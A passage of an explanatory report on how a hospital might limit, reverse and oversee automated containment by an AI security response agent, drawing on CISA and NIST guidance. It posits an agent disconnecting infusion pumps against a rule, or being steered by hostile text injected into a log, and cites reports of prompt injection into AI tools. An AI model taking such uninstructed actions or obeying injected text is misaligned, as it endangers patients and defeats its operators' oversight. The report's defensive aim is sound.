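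Even for laptops, a correct threshold can lead the system to isolate too many machines. The hospital's average alert has a 0.98% chance of being real, almost exactly the laptop threshold. If 2,000 laptop alerts a day scored slightly above that threshold, the system would isolate up to 2,000 laptops. The $200 estimate assumes that the user can borrow another laptop for an hour, which is no longer true when hundreds are offline. The system applies the threshold to each alert separately, so the hospital also needs a limit on the total number of isolated laptops.

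Vendors publish attack speeds every year, but figures on how often automatic containment hits the wrong target are hard to find. CyberAlly imposed mistaken blocks in the seaport exercises, so the problem does occur. The CISA-led guidance warns that false alarms from AI could cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, but this warning doesn't show how often they do. Without better evidence, a hospital shouldn't accept a vendor's general claim that its system is accurate enough.

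Attackers may also try to provoke mistakes. Criminals now attack AI tools as well as the computers those tools protect. CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes malicious prompts injected into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, although this figure is not evidence that anyone tricked a response system into isolating machines.

### What official guidance recommends

None of the official documents discussed here requires the hospital to keep a person in charge of containment. The CISA-led principles recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also recommend setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI, planning how to bypass an AI system that fails, and logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. The document states that all actions under it are voluntary. Several security vendors,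 including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it, so some people in the industry share this caution.

The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure, and its examples include dams and wastewater treatment. Its definition of equipment that can harm people also covers systems that deliver biological or chemical agents, so the advice fits infusion pumps and drug dispensing well.

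NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, applies the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It lists automated lockdown among the opportunities for defence but recommends that people review and validate AI-enabled responses. It also calls for rapidly disabling an agent's autonomy and privileges if attackers compromise it.

The December 2025 version is a preliminary draft. NIST took public comments until 30 January 2026 and held more working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use that term for AI in most official communications, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains. The new name does not limit the profile to unusually powerful systems.

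On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but can also apply to organisations that use agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight.

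The hospital's response agent would fit the definition if it disconnected a ward's infusion pumps on its own initiative, despite a rule against it. If hostile text in a log led it to disconnect them, the agencies would not treat this as primarily a control incident, because they count injected instructions as instructions. In both cases, the hospital needs a way to stop the agent immediately. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend having shutdown policies that also cover monitoring failures, and checking that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts the agent.

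### Reversible actions and limits on scale

The hospital can limit the harm from mistakes by choosing actions that analysts can reverse quickly. When the system isolates a laptop, it can leave one connection open to the SOC so that an analyst can reconnect the laptop remotely. It can suspend an account for 30 minutes instead of deleting it. A person should approve any irreversible action, such as wiping a disk.

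Reconnecting a machine doesn't undo harm such as a missed dose. Staff therefore need a way to work while the machine is offline, and nurses should practise dispensing drugs by hand. The CISA-led guidance warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skills to operate equipment without it.

A limit on how many laptops the system can isolate without approval addresses the problem of 2,000 isolated laptops. If the hospital set the limit at 20 an hour, the worst hour of mistakes would cost about $4,000, at $200 per laptop. Without a limit, a faulty update could isolate all 5,000 of the hospital's computers, which would cost at least $1 million and probably much more.

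A real attack that spreads quickly could reach the limit within minutes. The system should then send the on-call analyst one question about the whole group of machines, with the evidence common to them. An attacker might also use up the limit with decoys before the real attack. The hospital could make this harder, but not impossible, by reserving five of the 20 isolations for alerts with very high threat estimates.

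### Authority agreed in advance

These limits depend on someone being available to decide what happens beyond them. If an analyst at 02:14 has to find out who may disconnect the dispensing server, the search itself adds to D. Managers, analysts and clinical staff should settle this beforehand and write it down:

| Target | What the system may do alone | Who may go further | If nobody answers within ten minutes |
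|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | Isolate it, within the hourly limit | On-call analyst | The laptop stays isolated |
| Staff account | Suspend it for 30 minutes | On-call analyst | The system renews the suspension once and calls a manager |
| Scan archive | Block bulk copying, except scheduled transfers | Analyst and duty radiologist | The block stays, and doctors can still open scans |
| Drug-dispensing server | Cut its internet connection | Analyst and duty pharmacist | The analyst may isolate it if nurses can dispense by hand |
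| Infusion pumps | Nothing | Clinical engineer | The system calls the deputy engineer |

Unlike a general level of autonomy, the table also covers what happens when the responsible person is asleep or busy. That default has to be chosen, even if it is to leave a machine connected. If nobody responds, the system should favour containing the laptop, since a mistake there would do little harm. It should favour leaving the pumps running, even though this gives a real attacker more time.

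The same document should name who may skip update stages in an emergency and who may reverse an automatic action. Analysts need explicit permission to reconnect a machine when they believe the system isolated it by mistake. Otherwise they may leave it isolated for fear of being blamed for a later attack, and a mistake that should last ten minutes could last all night.

The hospital should test these arrangements with occasional drills, including at night. If the duty pharmacist takes 25 minutes to answer on average, the hospital can't use a ten-minute response to estimate D for the dispensing server. It would then have to improve the rota, give someone else the authority, or let the system do more on its own.
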